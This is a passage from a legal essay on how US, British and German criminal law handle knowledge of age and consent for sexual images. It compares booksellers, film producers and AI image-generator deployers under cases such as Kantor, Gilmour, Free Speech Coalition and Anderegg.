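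Frankfurter also warned against letting a seller excuse himself by "studious avoidance of knowledge". American courts now treat such avoidance as a form of knowledge. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which a company copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him about the copying. The test requires the same "high probability" as the *Model Penal Code*, but the accused must also take deliberate steps to avoid learning the fact. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* notes that the ruling could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

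The standard is demanding. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Deliberate Ignorance* bars a finding of knowledge against a defendant who was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". *United States v. Heredia* (2007), in which the court approved an earlier version, shows how much can depend on timing. The police found drugs in a car that Heredia was driving. She said that she became suspicious only after passing the last exit before a checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to stop and look. If the jury had believed her, it would have found that she had no real chance to check her suspicion. A film dealer who could check by telephone would find it harder to make that claim.

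A dealer who never thinks about age commits no offence under the federal distribution section, however careless he is. Nor does one who suspects that a film might include a minor but thinks it unlikely. If the producer is abroad and the dealer is merely careless, a child's image may circulate with nobody to prosecute until someone tells a seller that the performer is a minor. Kozinski's recklessness standard would make some of these dealers liable, and after *Osborne* a legislature could probably adopt it. It would still protect a seller who did not consciously choose to run the risk.

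### A company that never looks at the images

Suppose a user generates an intimate picture of a real person with one company's tool and posts it on another company's website, which stores the file without opening it. The 1977 Act concerned images made by using real minors in sexual conduct, so other statutes would cover much generated material. The reasoning in *X-Citement* still fits this host well. The site resembles the druggist with the envelope of photographs, and a messaging service that relays the file resembles the courier. Section 230 would not protect either company from a federal criminal charge, so both would have to rely on the knowledge requirement.

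*Smith* fits less well because Brennan's argument depended on how little one shopkeeper can read, whereas a host can run software over every file. If the software can recognise a nude picture of an obvious child, a host that declines to use it cannot plausibly say that inspection would leave it with almost nothing to offer. Brennan's argument still holds for facts that the software cannot detect. A strict rule about the exact age of a young-looking adult, or about her consent, would lead the host to remove everything doubtful, as Gottesman predicted film sellers would.

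Deliberate avoidance is also harder to prove against a large host. If its staff know that one upload in a thousand is illegal, they can be nearly certain that they are storing illegal images, but any particular file is very unlikely to be one. The jury instruction is about a particular fact, such as whether there were drugs in this car, and a host could truthfully answer that it had no reason to suspect this file. A dealer with a few hundred tapes and a disreputable supplier is much more exposed. Once a complaint identifies the file, the host can no longer give that answer, which is why later removal laws were based on notice.

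The analogy to a bookseller fails for the company whose model made the picture. A seller of books and films chooses from existing works, so he can ask who published a book, and one check on a film's cast covers every copy he sells. A generator makes a new image for each request, so checking one woman's age does not help the company determine the next woman's. Notice is also less effective, because a seller can take an illegal tape off the shelf, but a company that deletes an illegal picture still has a model that can make another like it.

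On the other hand, the company can switch off nudification alone, as xAI did for users in Minnesota, and the public then loses much less lawful material than Brennan feared. Smith had no such option, because he could not tell which unread books were obscene and could protect himself only by stocking fewer of all kinds. The public's loss could be far greater if the company instead refused every picture of a real person, or all nudity, including medical and artistic work. One company's refusal may also affect millions of users at once, whereas a reader who could not find a book at Smith's shop could try another.

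The company also cannot say, as the druggist could, that it merely passed on something sealed. Its system received the instructions and produced the image, even if no employee saw either. This makes the company look more like the producer of a film than the seller, but it has never met the woman in the photograph, and the Court treated producers more severely because they meet the performers.

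## Film producers: liability without knowledge of age

The people who filmed the performer in Gottesman's tapes said she had deceived them about her age. In 1984, when she was 16, a talent agent hired her for a film that Ronald Kantor and Rupert McNee were producing. Prosecutors charged the agent and both producers under section 2251(a) of the federal criminal code, which covers anyone who uses a minor in sexually explicit conduct to make a picture of it. Nobody claimed that the film was obscene, so it would have been lawful if she had been 18. Kantor and McNee accepted that she was 16 and asked only to tell the jury why they had believed otherwise.

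### Producers who said they had checked

The producers planned to show that the performer had used a California photo identity card and other official papers, and that her agent had vouched for her. She had already appeared in two men's magazines that the industry trusted to check their models' ages. By the producers' account, nobody suggested that she was a minor until two years after they made the film. The trial judge decided that the jury could hear this evidence. The government could not have appealed an acquittal, so it asked the Ninth Circuit to overrule the judge before the trial.

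In *United States v. United States District Court* (1988), which lawyers usually call *Kantor*, the Ninth Circuit first agreed with the government that prosecutors did not have to prove the producer knew the child's age. The original bills had applied to anyone who "knowingly" employed a minor in sexually explicit films, but Congress removed the word after the Justice Department warned that it might require such proof.

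However, the court held by two votes to one that the First Amendment entitles a producer to a defence of reasonable mistake. Judge Kozinski, writing for the majority, reasoned from *Smith*. A bookseller could in theory protect himself by reading his whole stock, but a producer might make every possible inquiry and still go to prison, because witnesses lie and forged papers can be convincing. Facing up to ten years on each count, producers would avoid casting young-looking adults, which would deprive those actors of work and audiences of the films. Kozinski admitted that salacious films were "intrinsically unworthy of much solicitude", but added that a serious film about child abuse might also need young-looking actors.

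*Kantor* did not give producers the protection sellers have. Congress could punish a producer who was reckless or even negligent about age, because a producer is in a position to learn the ages of the people he employs. It could not severely punish one who had "diligently investigated the matter" and reasonably concluded that the performer was an adult. The constitutional minimum for producers is therefore close to negligence, and the accused bears the burden of proof.

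Under the Ninth Circuit's *Sexual Exploitation of Child*, a model jury instruction last updated in August 2026, the accused must prove that he did not know the child's real age and had no reasonable way to learn it. He must do so by clear and convincing evidence, which means showing that his account is highly probable. This standard is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt but higher than the ordinary civil standard. Kozinski borrowed it from civil fraud claims, because a producer who raises the defence is in effect accusing the performer of fraud. The burden is also heavier than the Irish one that failed in 2023. In *United States v. Sparks* (2025), the Ninth Circuit saw no reason to lower its standard, though the ruling is unpublished and does not bind later courts.

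Judge Beezer, dissenting in *Kantor*, thought producers needed no defence because they could always find out a performer's age, which he called "as close to a certainty as we ever encounter". A producer who doubted an identity card could write to the performer's birthplace for a certified birth certificate, and if no record existed, the government would struggle to prove her age as well. Kozinski replied that this works only if the producer knows her real name, which someone with forged papers is unlikely to give. Kozinski seems right about that, but Beezer also made an argument that does not depend on documents, which is that a producer who cannot establish a performer's age can hire someone else. He thought this a reasonable burden to impose to protect children from their own "unreasoned, desperate choices".

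### The circuits that refused the defence

In *X-Citement* the U.S. Supreme Court discussed producers only in passing, because Gottesman was a seller. It reasoned in a footnote that producers can more conveniently find out performers' ages, so "it thus makes sense to impose the risk of error on producers". Since then, every federal appeals court that has decided the question has rejected *Kantor*'s defence. The First, Fourth, Sixth, Seventh, Eighth and Eleventh Circuits had done so by 2018, and the Third did in 2020.

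The footnote supports these courts less than it first appears to. It states that prosecutors can convict a producer without proving that he knew the performer's age. *Kantor* held the same, and the Supreme Court cited it there. The footnote does not mention the defence. In *Gilmour v. Rogerson* (1997), the Eighth Circuit inferred that the Supreme Court had deliberately avoided the question of the defence, and treated it as open.

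Gilmour, a professional photographer in Iowa, took explicit pictures of a 17-year-old girl. He testified that he had looked at her driving licence and that her boyfriend had told him she was 22. The Iowa courts excluded all evidence of his mistake, and the Eighth Circuit upheld the conviction by two votes to one, for three reasons. First, a state may want to discourage minors from posing as adults, and a mistake-of-age defence would typically rest on evidence that the minor was willing and perhaps deceitful. Second, a producer deals directly with the child, and a prudent photographer can confirm the age of "virtually every young-looking model". Third, adult pornography lies near the edge of what the First Amendment protects, so losing some of it matters less.

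Judge Arnold's dissent answered each of the majority's points. He asked where the majority had found data that minors in these cases are typically deceitful, and observed that a sensible defence would require the accused to make inquiries. He traced the idea that sexual material deserves less protection to Scalia's dissent in *X-Citement* and to part of an older opinion that never had majority support. He also found the comparison with sex offences imperfect. As the law then stood, nobody had a constitutional right to sex outside marriage, but people did have a right to take erotic pictures of adults, so a strict rule for photographers discouraged something the Constitution protects.

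Arnold's best argument was that if checking is as easy as the majority said, the defence will hardly ever succeed, so allowing it will do little harm. But if almost nobody who checks properly is deceived, the lack of a defence should also deter few careful producers. The dispute therefore seems to concern very few people, and whether to imprison someone who did everything a careful producer would do is more a question of fairness than of lost speech.

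The fullest case for refusing a mistake-of-age defence comes from the Fourth Circuit's *Malloy* (2009), which the Sixth Circuit quoted and adopted in *United States v. Humphrey* (2010). The Fourth Circuit reasoned that federal law already requires producers of sexually explicit films to check performers' ages, and that only films with young-looking actors are at risk. Prosecutors often cannot trace the child and must prove age from the pictures alone, so most cases involve someone who is unmistakably a child, and a producer who hires a young-looking adult has little to fear. The court also reasoned that demand for such films is high enough that producers will keep making them despite a slim chance of prosecution.

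The last two of these points are weak. One relies on prosecutors rarely using a power they have. The other relies on producers carrying on despite the law, in which case the law does little to protect 17-year-olds. The point about checking is much better because it explains how strict liability might change what producers do without driving them out of lawful work.

Most defendants who sought the defence were not film companies, and few could have met the Ninth Circuit's terms. Humphrey had secretly filmed himself with a girl of 15 whom he had first paid to clean his house. In the Third Circuit's *United States v. William Tyson* (2020), the accused had taken a 17-year-old across state lines for prostitution and recorded a video of her. The judges said *Kantor* was of limited use to him, partly because it concerned a film that was not obscene. Courts could refuse the defence in such cases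 without deciding how to treat a producer who had seen convincing forged proof of age.

The Eighth Circuit decided a harder case, *United States v. Kucera*, in August 2026. Kucera said that two girls and his co-defendant had told him the girls were adults. He argued that the Supreme Court had changed the law in *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), which required proof that a foreigner charged with possessing a gun knew he was in the country unlawfully. The court answered that section 2251(a) has no comparable wording and belongs to a long tradition of strict liability for a child's age. Judge Kelly agreed only because earlier rulings bound the court, and would otherwise have asked both sides for written argument on the defence. Kelly thought Kucera might be one of the rare defendants who had acted reasonably in verifying that the person was an adult.

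The distinction between producing and possessing illegal images also affects which charges prosecutors pursue. In the Eighth Circuit case *United States v. Wilson* (2009), Wilson was originally charged with two counts of production and two of possession. The government dropped the possession counts before trial and later acknowledged that it did so to avoid having to prove he knew the girl was a minor. The production counts were more serious but easier to prove, because they did not require proof of that knowledge.

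The Supreme Court has repeatedly declined to settle the disagreement. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2018), filed against Marcus Fifer's petition, gives the main arguments for not settling it. The department argued that section 2251(a) could not be too broad because it reaches only pictures of real children, which have no constitutional protection. It also argued that even if the fear of prosecution did affect lawful work, checking a performer's age is relatively easy, and the statute would push producers to check rather than to stop filming. It added that amateurs may know their subjects personally. The first argument does not answer Brennan, who struck down the ordinance in *Smith* although it punished only unprotected books.

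The department also said that the petitioners would have lost in the Ninth Circuit. Fifer had never asked for a document, and the 16-year-old whom police found in his flat had hidden because she was a minor and he was a registered sex offender. Another defendant, McCloud, claimed that one girl had shown him false identification, but according to the department's brief in his case (2010), it gave her age as 17, still below the limit. In both briefs, the department also asked the Supreme Court to wait while the Ninth Circuit reconsidered *Kantor* in the light of *X-Citement*, but sixteen years after the first brief, the Ninth Circuit still tells juries about the defence.

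### A duty that producers can meet

Courts that refuse the defence rely heavily on a separate statute that requires producers to check performers' ages. Section 2257 of Title 18, the U.S. federal criminal code, dates from 1988, the year of *Kantor*. Anyone who produces pictures of actual sexually explicit conduct must examine an identity document for every performer and record the performer's date of birth and any other names the performer has used. The producer must let government inspectors see these records and label every copy, including every page of a website, with the place where they are kept. A first violation carries up to five years in prison.

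The duty to check and record performers' ages makes strict liability less harsh because producers know what care is required of them. Strict liability alone would send a producer to prison if a performer turned out to be 17, without specifying how to avoid this. The records also help sellers who never met the performer. A seller commits an offence by knowingly selling a film without the required label, but has no duty to find out whether the records are accurate. The producer, who is best placed to check a performer's age, does so, and the seller relies on the label.

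A producer who examines a skilfully forged identity document and records the false date of birth has complied with section 2257, but outside the Ninth Circuit he can still go to prison under section 2251(a). In the Ninth Circuit, the record would be his best evidence that he could not reasonably have learned the truth. If Congress meant to protect producers who make the checks, *Kantor* seems to fit that aim better than the rulings against it. Later in 2020 the Third Circuit, which had relied on the section 2257 duty in *Tyson*, held that the duty violated the First Amendment as applied to some producers.

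### Does an image generator resemble a producer?

If the woman in the photograph from the invented request is really 17, the deployer's system has made an intimate image of a minor. Some of the people suing xAI over Grok's images call the company a producer because its system makes the images. But the courts treated Kantor more strictly than Gottesman because he could find out more about the performer's age, not because he had made something. Whether a company created the image may decide a Section 230 dispute, but creating it does not by itself show that the company should bear the risk of a mistake about age.

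The wording of section 2251(a) is a difficulty even before those reasons are considered. The offence is to use a minor "to engage in" sexually explicit conduct for the purpose of making a picture, and the girl in an edited photograph has not engaged in any. Courts already disagree about an easier case. In *United States v. Hutton* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had secretly filmed a minor who was undressed but doing nothing sexual. The *Hutton Cert Petition* (2026) asked the Supreme Court to resolve a conflict among the circuits over such recordings. A girl whose clothed photograph someone else alters has done even less. Other statutes may cover the image, but the reasons for being strict with producers would still need to apply to the company.

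The reason judges give most often for holding producers liable without knowledge of age is that a producer meets the performer. A deployer has only a file and, like Gottesman, cannot question the girl in the photograph. Congress has elsewhere expressly made strict liability depend on this kind of contact. Under the sex-trafficking law that also applied to Kucera, prosecutors need not prove knowledge or recklessness about a minor's age if the accused had a "reasonable opportunity to observe" the minor. Kucera had met both girls. Software that analyses a photograph might be said to observe something, but the exception for age grew out of face-to-face cases. In *United States v. Jones* the Ninth Circuit repeated that the exception concerns an accused who "personally confronts the victim".

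The deployer's distance from the people in the photographs is partly its own choice, though. A film studio that left all casting to an agent could hardly expect more lenient treatment because its owner had never met the performers. A deployer could likewise accept only photographs of people who present themselves to the service, show an identity document and agree to the image. It would then be in much the same position as a film producer, and could reasonably be expected to bear the remaining risk of forgery. A company that offers the feature without such a check has given up the chance to ask. That seems a good argument for holding it to a standard of care, but a weaker one for strict liability, because it assumes the check was practical.

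The second reason is that producers can check documents, which depends largely on their bargaining power. A performer wants the part, so a producer can refuse to film until he has seen her papers. The girl in the uploaded photograph wants nothing from the deployer and may not know about the request. Beezer suggested writing for a birth certificate, but that requires a name and a place of birth, which the deployer could get only from the user, and a dishonest user could give an adult's details. The cost is also different, because a deployer would have to pay to check each new face, even though the image may earn it nothing.

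The reasoning about film producers fits AI companies best on the question of what the public would lose. A strict rule about sexual images of real people would mainly deprive the public of realistic intimate pictures that AI generates from photographs of consenting adults. That is a narrower category than films with young-looking actors, and few people have so far argued that it has much artistic or political value. The loss stays small only if the company can withdraw that feature without withdrawing others.

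The supporting arguments from *Malloy* fit AI deployers badly. Judges could call the risk to a lawful producer slim because he hires few people. A studio that hires 50 performers a year, with checks that fail once in a thousand times, would expect to film a minor by mistake about once in twenty years. A deployer that answered a million requests with equally good checks would expect a thousand mistakes. Profit is also unlikely to keep a general chatbot company in this business, since it earns its money elsewhere and would probably drop the feature at the first serious threat. A specialist "nudify" service has nothing else to sell and is more likely to stay. Strict liability may therefore first remove the companies that would have taken the most care, although many people would accept that result for intimate images of real people.

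The first reason in *Gilmour* hardly applies. Iowa wanted to stop minors from passing themselves off as adults to get work, and the judges did not want a photographer to escape liability by proving that the girl had lied. In the invented request, the user lied. A mistake-of-age defence for the deployer would depend on what the user said and how the company responded, not on the girl's conduct. Beezer's comparison with child labour laws is also weaker here, because those laws control how people make a product, and nobody made this girl work or pose. The wrong is in the finished image and its circulation. It still harms her seriously, but the harm is closer to what a seller adds than to what a producer inflicts on a performer.

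A duty like that in section 2257 would change the comparison, and as worded, the section may already cover some generators. Since 2006 it has covered anyone who creates a "computer-manipulated image of an actual human being". The hosting exception does not help a generator, because it applies only to services that do not select or alter the content. But section 2257 concerns actual sexual conduct, and an edited picture may show conduct that never took place. The U.S. Code's *Record keeping requirements for simulated sexual conduct* extend similar duties to simulated scenes, again including computer-manipulated images of real people. Both provisions use the word "performers", and it is doubtful that a court would apply it to someone who never knew about the picture. If a court did, a deployer would have to see the identity document of everyone whose photograph a user asked it to sexualise.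 Few could do so for strangers, so the duty would in effect ban that use.

*Kantor*'s defence raises a different problem because it requires proof that the accused "could not reasonably have learned" the performer's age. Read literally, this helps a deployer most when age is hardest to check. A company that never collects names, never asks for documents and receives photographs from anonymous users can truthfully say that it could not have learned a girl's age. Kozinski cannot have meant to reward that, since he described the protected person as a producer who had investigated carefully and been deceived. When nobody at the company can check an external fact, Beezer's answer is more useful: someone who cannot establish the age should not make the picture. A workable defence for deployers would therefore have to require both that the company could not reasonably have found out the age and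 that it was reasonable to make the image without knowing it.

Alternatively, the producer may be the user. In the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), prosecutors charged the user of an image generator with producing the images. The deployer might then be charged only with helping, and the law on helpers is much more lenient. In the First Circuit's *United States v. Encarnación-Ruiz* (2015), a man had pleaded guilty to aiding the production of a film with a girl of 14 after the trial judge barred him from arguing that he was mistaken about her age. The government argued that because the main offender need not know the age, neither must a helper. The appeals court disagreed and set the conviction aside. It relied on *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), a case about a drug deal in which someone fired a gun, where the Supreme Court held that a helper must know in advance the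 facts that make up the crime, early enough to "opt to walk away".

A deployer's liability therefore depends on whether it is classed as a producer or as the user's helper. As a producer it could be liable whatever it knew, but as a helper it could be liable only if it knew that this girl was a minor. Neither result depends on how much it could have found out. The system does far more to create the output than an ordinary helper would, but the user chose the girl, and only the user may have met her. A developer that merely published a model's weights is further from being a producer than either the deployer or the user. It does not learn of the request, so it never has the chance to withdraw that *Rosemond* requires for liability as a helper.

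## Generated images of people who do not exist

A film producer can check an actor's age, but a figure that an image generator invents has no age to check. Legislators who wanted to cover sexual pictures of invented children have therefore made the law depend on how old the figure looks rather than on a person's actual age. This helps AI companies, because software can assess how old a figure looks but cannot discover a date of birth. It also extends the criminal law to pictures made without harming a child, an extension that American judges have resisted for more than twenty years.

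### "Appears to be" a minor

Until 1996, U.S. federal child pornography law covered only images made with real children. The Child Pornography Prevention Act of that year added any picture, including a computer-generated one, that "is, or appears to be, of a minor" engaging in sexually explicit conduct. A trade association for the adult entertainment industry sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck the provision down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002).

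Justice Kennedy's majority opinion returned to *New York v. Ferber* (1982), in which the Court had allowed states to ban sexual pictures of children even when they were not obscene, because a child had been abused to make them. The pictures recorded the abuse, their circulation renewed the harm, and their sale paid for more. Kennedy reasoned that none of this applies when no child took part. The government could still ban obscene pictures, but the 1996 Act did not apply the legal test for obscenity. Under that test, a work is obscene only if, judged as a whole and by community standards, it appeals to an unhealthy interest in sex, if its depiction of sexual conduct is patently offensive, and if it has no serious value as literature, art, politics or science. Under the Act, a single explicit scene could make a film illegal, whatever the value of the rest. Kennedy cited film versions of *Romeo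 and Juliet* as works at risk. *Ferber* had suggested that a director who needed such a scene could cast a young-looking adult or simulate it, but the 1996 Act made both alternatives criminal.

The government also argued that prosecutors could no longer prove that a realistic picture showed a real child. The external fact here is whether the child exists, rather than her age. Kennedy accepted that the proof might be hard but would not let the government ban lawful pictures to make it easier. He wrote that protected speech "does not become unprotected merely because it resembles" unlawful speech.

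The Act contained a defence for distributors who could prove they had used only real people, all of them adults. Kennedy thought this put the burden of proof on the wrong party. A seller who had not made the film might be unable to find out who the actors were, or whether they existed. The defence did not cover possession, and it was useless to somebody who had made the picture entirely by computer, since he had used no adult actors. Kennedy left open whether a fuller defence might have saved the law.

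Unlike the majority, Justice O'Connor distinguished films in which adults look young from computer-generated images of children. She agreed that Congress could not ban the films, but she would have upheld the ban on computer-generated images if courts read "appears to be" as "virtually indistinguishable from" a real child. Two other justices agreed with her on this. Her distinction is useful for image generators because a ban limited to invented figures would not take work from real adults who look young, as an appearance test for films does.

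### The 2003 law

Congress tried again in 2003 and partly followed O'Connor. One provision of the new law covers computer images that an ordinary viewer would find "indistinguishable" from a picture of a real minor, but not drawings or cartoons. The law also widens the defence, which now covers possession and lets the accused avoid conviction by proving either that everyone shown was an adult or that nobody used a real minor to make the picture. In effect, the law presumes that a realistic picture shows a real child and leaves the accused to prove otherwise. A user who generated the picture can probably do this from his own files. Someone who merely received it may be unable to, which was Kennedy's worry. Whether the Constitution allows this presumption is unsettled.

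The other provision, Section 1466A of the U.S. Code (*Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*), covers visual depictions of any kind, including drawings, cartoons and sculptures, and does not require proof "that the minor depicted actually exist". A depiction can fall under the section in two ways. It may depict a minor in sexually explicit conduct and be obscene, which keeps the statute within the limits that Kennedy described. Or it may show someone who "is, or appears to be" a minor in certain graphic acts and lack serious value. The second version brings back the "appears to be" wording that the Court had struck down and uses only one of the three parts of the obscenity test, so it seems much more open to challenge.

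Section 1466A requires the accused to act "knowingly", so it is not a strict liability offence. If courts apply the rule in *Hamling*, the accused must have known what the picture contained. A user who asked for the picture and looked at it would find it hard to deny knowing this, but a deployer can still argue that no employee saw it. Under an appearance test, liability does not depend on the unknown fact about the person in the picture, but the test does not settle the question in *Bouck* of whether a company knows what its software processes.

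### *Anderegg*

The leading case on AI images under section 1466A concerns an individual user. Prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing obscene pictures of minors, and with transferring them to a child under 16. They conceded that the pictures show no real child and cannot be linked to one. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the others, and in August 2026 the Seventh Circuit affirmed the dismissal.

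In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone for keeping obscene films in his own home. *Osborne*, the Ohio case on recklessness about age, made an exception for pictures of real children, because punishing possession might shrink the market for abuse. The government wanted the same exception for generated pictures. It argued that offenders use them to groom children, that they make abuse seem normal, that banning them would reduce demand for real material, and that investigators will waste time looking for children who do not exist. The appeals judges answered that the Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002 and that only the Supreme Court could overrule that decision. Kennedy's 2002 opinion had left room for proof of a stronger link between such pictures and abuse, but the government repeated its old arguments. The judges looked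 at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive.

Two of the three judges added that they would welcome guidance from the Supreme Court. They also mentioned an argument the government had not made. Researchers had found hundreds of abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators, so demand for generated pictures might increase demand for real ones as training material. That would bring back the reasoning of *Osborne*, although the judges had no evidence on this point. It may be the government's most promising argument because it links images of invented people to real victims. But a rule based on it would replace one external fact with another, because liability would depend on how a particular model was trained, which a person who downloads the model usually can't know.

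The indictment therefore still includes the other three charges but not possession. Calvert (2026) also argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the case shows the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law.

The ruling gives users only limited protection, because anyone who generates an obscene picture at home has also produced it, and Anderegg still faces the production charge. It does not protect deployers, since *Stanley* protects a person at home and carries no right to have somebody else supply the material. An American adult may therefore be free to keep a picture at home even though a company would commit a crime by knowingly making it and sending it to him.

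### Britain: the impression a picture gives

Parliament adopted an appearance test in 1994, when it extended the Protection of Children Act 1978 to "pseudo-photographs", meaning images, computer-made or otherwise, that look like photographs. If a pseudo-photograph gives the impression that the person shown is a child, meaning anyone under 18, courts must treat it as showing a child, even if some of the body's features are an adult's. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 applies a similar test to drawings and other non-photographic images, including those of imaginary children, but only if they are pornographic and grossly offensive or otherwise obscene. It exempts images from films that the official classification board has approved. British law has no equivalent of *Stanley*, so keeping such pictures at home is also an offence.

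The rule for pseudo-photographs can, oddly, treat a real adult as a child. A genuine nude photograph of a 19-year-old who looks 15 is outside the 1978 Act because she is 19. If she uses an image generator to make a similar picture of herself, proof of her age will not help her, because the court must go by the impression the picture gives. Jurors judge that impression. In *R v Land* (1998), which concerned real photographs, the Court of Appeal thought a jury as well placed as an expert to decide whether the person shown was a child.

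In English law too, liability is not strict just because it depends on how the image looks. In *R v Smith and Jayson* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that a person "makes" an indecent image of a child only by a deliberate act, knowing that the result is or is likely to be such an image. That test fits a user who chose the request but, as with section 1466A, is harder to apply to a deployer that processes requests automatically.

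### Britain: the tool and the right to test it

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will make it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images. A "thing" can be a program, a file or an online service, and the maximum sentence is five years. A conviction will not require proof that any particular picture shows a real child, or even that a picture exists.

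The required state of mind varies with the party's role. Someone who makes or adapts the tool commits the offence because of what the tool is for. Someone who possesses or supplies a tool made by others has a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. This standard is close to negligence, with the burden of proof on the accused. A service that merely stores a user's upload is not liable until it actually knows that the file is such a tool, and it must then remove the file promptly. Company directors are personally liable only if they consented to or connived in the offence.

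Whether the offence covers the developer of a general model depends on the words "made or adapted for use". A model that can produce illegal pictures among millions of lawful ones was not, on a natural reading, made for that use, even if its developer took too little care. The UK government's May 2026 factsheet on the Act says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and that it targets people who optimise models for abuse imagery. A factsheet does not bind a court, but this one fits the Act's wording. Careless developers therefore fall outside this offence, and any duty on them has to come from another source.

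Criminal law had also stopped careful developers from learning what their models could do. A developer who tests whether a model will make illegal pictures may make some, and making or possessing them is a crime. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that the government would let "authorised testers", including child safety charities and technology firms, examine models before release. According to the factsheet, the Act gives a minister the power to permit suitable organisations to possess image-generating tools for purposes such as testing. Under a standard based on care or knowledge, courts could hardly blame a developer for failing to discover a danger it could not legally test for.

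The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces, notes that only certain provisions took effect on 29 June. In late August, the official text still marked the image-generator offences as not in force. Until they take effect, prosecutors have to rely on the older laws against the pictures themselves.

### Germany: when a provider becomes a helper

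German law offers a different way to hold the company liable. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) had two public prosecutors and two legal scholars separately assess the same scenario, in which a user deliberately generates realistic abuse images with a freely downloadable, general-purpose model. The team then varied the scenario one feature at a time and worked through the lawyers' disagreements until they reached a common view.

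In Germany, this offence requires at least *conditional intent*, which means seeing that the result may happen and accepting it, so carelessness is not enough. Conditional intent is slightly narrower than recklessness. The main offender is the user who asks for the picture. An individual responsible for the model, such as a researcher or a company's legal representative, may be guilty of aiding the user, but the company itself cannot be, because German criminal law does not punish companies.

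Whether a provider "accepted" the risk depends largely on its safeguards. If these match the state of the art and reduce the risk to a level the criminal law tolerates, a conviction for aiding is unlikely. Missing or outdated safeguards can suggest that the provider knowingly tolerated the danger. The relevant standard is the state of the art when the user gains access, which happens with every request to a hosted service but at the time of download for a downloadable model. A model left in a public archive for years may therefore become a legal risk to the person who put it there.

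Advertising a model for nudity can also help to prove intent, and advertising it for abuse images is enough to prove it. Technical expertise counts too, because an expert can less plausibly claim to have trusted that nobody would misuse the model. If a second company modifies the model, liability shifts mainly to that company, since the original developer is further from the user. A provider that learns its service is storing illegal pictures must remove them without delay, and one that sells users' histories knowing they include such pictures could itself be a main offender.

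Terms of use give a provider no protection. The lawyers thought that a clause forbidding users to make abuse images might even count against the provider, as evidence that it foresaw the danger. Taken alone, that would reward providers for leaving the clause out. The emphasis on safeguards partly corrects this, because a provider that foresees misuse and takes strong measures against it is in a good position. In practice, the intent requirement then works much like a duty of care for anyone who understands the technology. That seems sensible for image generators, but it stretches the idea of intent, and a court might not go that far.

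No German court has tested the analysis, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending case against a provider of generative AI. As a warning, they cite a 1998 case in which a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because customers could access illegal images through the internet service. A higher court overturned the sentence the following year.

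The German lawyers also distinguished realistic pictures from artistic ones. Someone who generates a non-realistic picture of this kind and does not mean to spread it commits no offence. *Stanley* gives more freedom, because in the United States a person may keep even a photorealistic picture at home if no real child is involved.

### What appearance tests gain and what they cost

The main gain is that a deployer can check every picture before the user sees it, without identity documents, contact with anyone, or having to work out whether the figure is real. Platforms already behave this way. Pfefferkorn writes in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* that courts and prosecutors must respect the constitutional difference between real and generated material, but that platforms, which have a legal duty to report abuse images, will probably report both. The volume alone makes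 sorting by hand unrealistic. America's national clearinghouse received roughly 36.2 million reports in 2023, according to *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026) from NAAG, the association of state attorneys general.

A deployer can inspect everything its system generates, so it lacks the excuse that protected the bookseller in *Smith*, at least for images that obviously depict children.

Near the age limit, a deployer's position is worse with generated images than with photographs of real people. If two careful viewers disagree about whether a photographed woman is 17 or 19, her birth certificate will show who was right. No document can settle that disagreement about an invented figure, so the legal answer is whatever a jury later says. A deployer that guesses wrong has failed to predict the jurors' opinion, not mistaken a fact, and that is a poor reason to punish anyone without fault.

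Companies will respond by leaving a safety margin, perhaps refusing sexual pictures of any figure who looks younger than 25. Gottesman, the film seller, predicted a similar response, but in his case the burden fell on real performers. With invented figures the burden is small, because a user who wants a lawful picture can ask for someone who looks 40. It is more serious for real adults who look young and upload pictures of themselves, since the software may apply the same margin to them. The accuracy of the software's age estimates then becomes important.

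Art is harder to protect. American obscenity law depends on the value of a work taken as a whole, but a generator usually makes one picture at a time. If a novelist requests an illustration for a serious graphic novel about abuse, the picture's value lies in pages the system never receives, so whether it is obscene depends on an external fact. The British exemption for classified films does not help someone still making the work. A cautious deployer will refuse the request, and the novelist can then draw the illustration or commission it, at some legal risk to themselves.

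An appearance test is easiest to justify for photorealistic pictures of obvious children. Viewers will rarely disagree about whether these show a child, little of the material has any artistic purpose, and its resemblance to real abuse images hampers investigators. Drawings do not hamper investigators in the same way, so the German distinction between the two is more convincing than the British and American laws that extend to imaginary children in cartoons.

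A child who appears to be invented may also be real. The UK factsheet describes a web page that linked to models optimised to depict 128 named victims. Someone who receives a picture from such a model may sincerely believe that it shows no real person. Under a law that depends on whether the child exists, that belief could be a defence, and the person who trained the model may be the only one able to show that the child is real. Under the British rule the belief makes no difference, because the picture gives the impression of a child either way.

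## Consent laws for intimate images

Software can estimate how old a person in an image looks, but an image of a real person does not show whether they consented to it. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, signed on 19 May 2025, addresses this problem in two ways. Publishing an intimate image of an adult without their consent can be a federal crime, and the prosecution must prove that they did not consent. Online platforms must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a complaint from the person shown, who does not have to prove anything first.

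### Publishing a picture of an adult

Suppose the user who typed "she is 22 and agrees" gets his picture and posts it on a public website, and she really is 22. The Act calls such a picture a *digital forgery*, meaning an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered by software, that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. Cartoons and crude edits therefore fall outside it, and so do pictures of people who do not exist. The maximum sentence is two years. To convict the user, prosecutors must prove that:

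- he used an online service to "knowingly publish" the forgery
- she did not consent to its publication
- she had not voluntarily exposed "what is depicted" in a public or commercial setting
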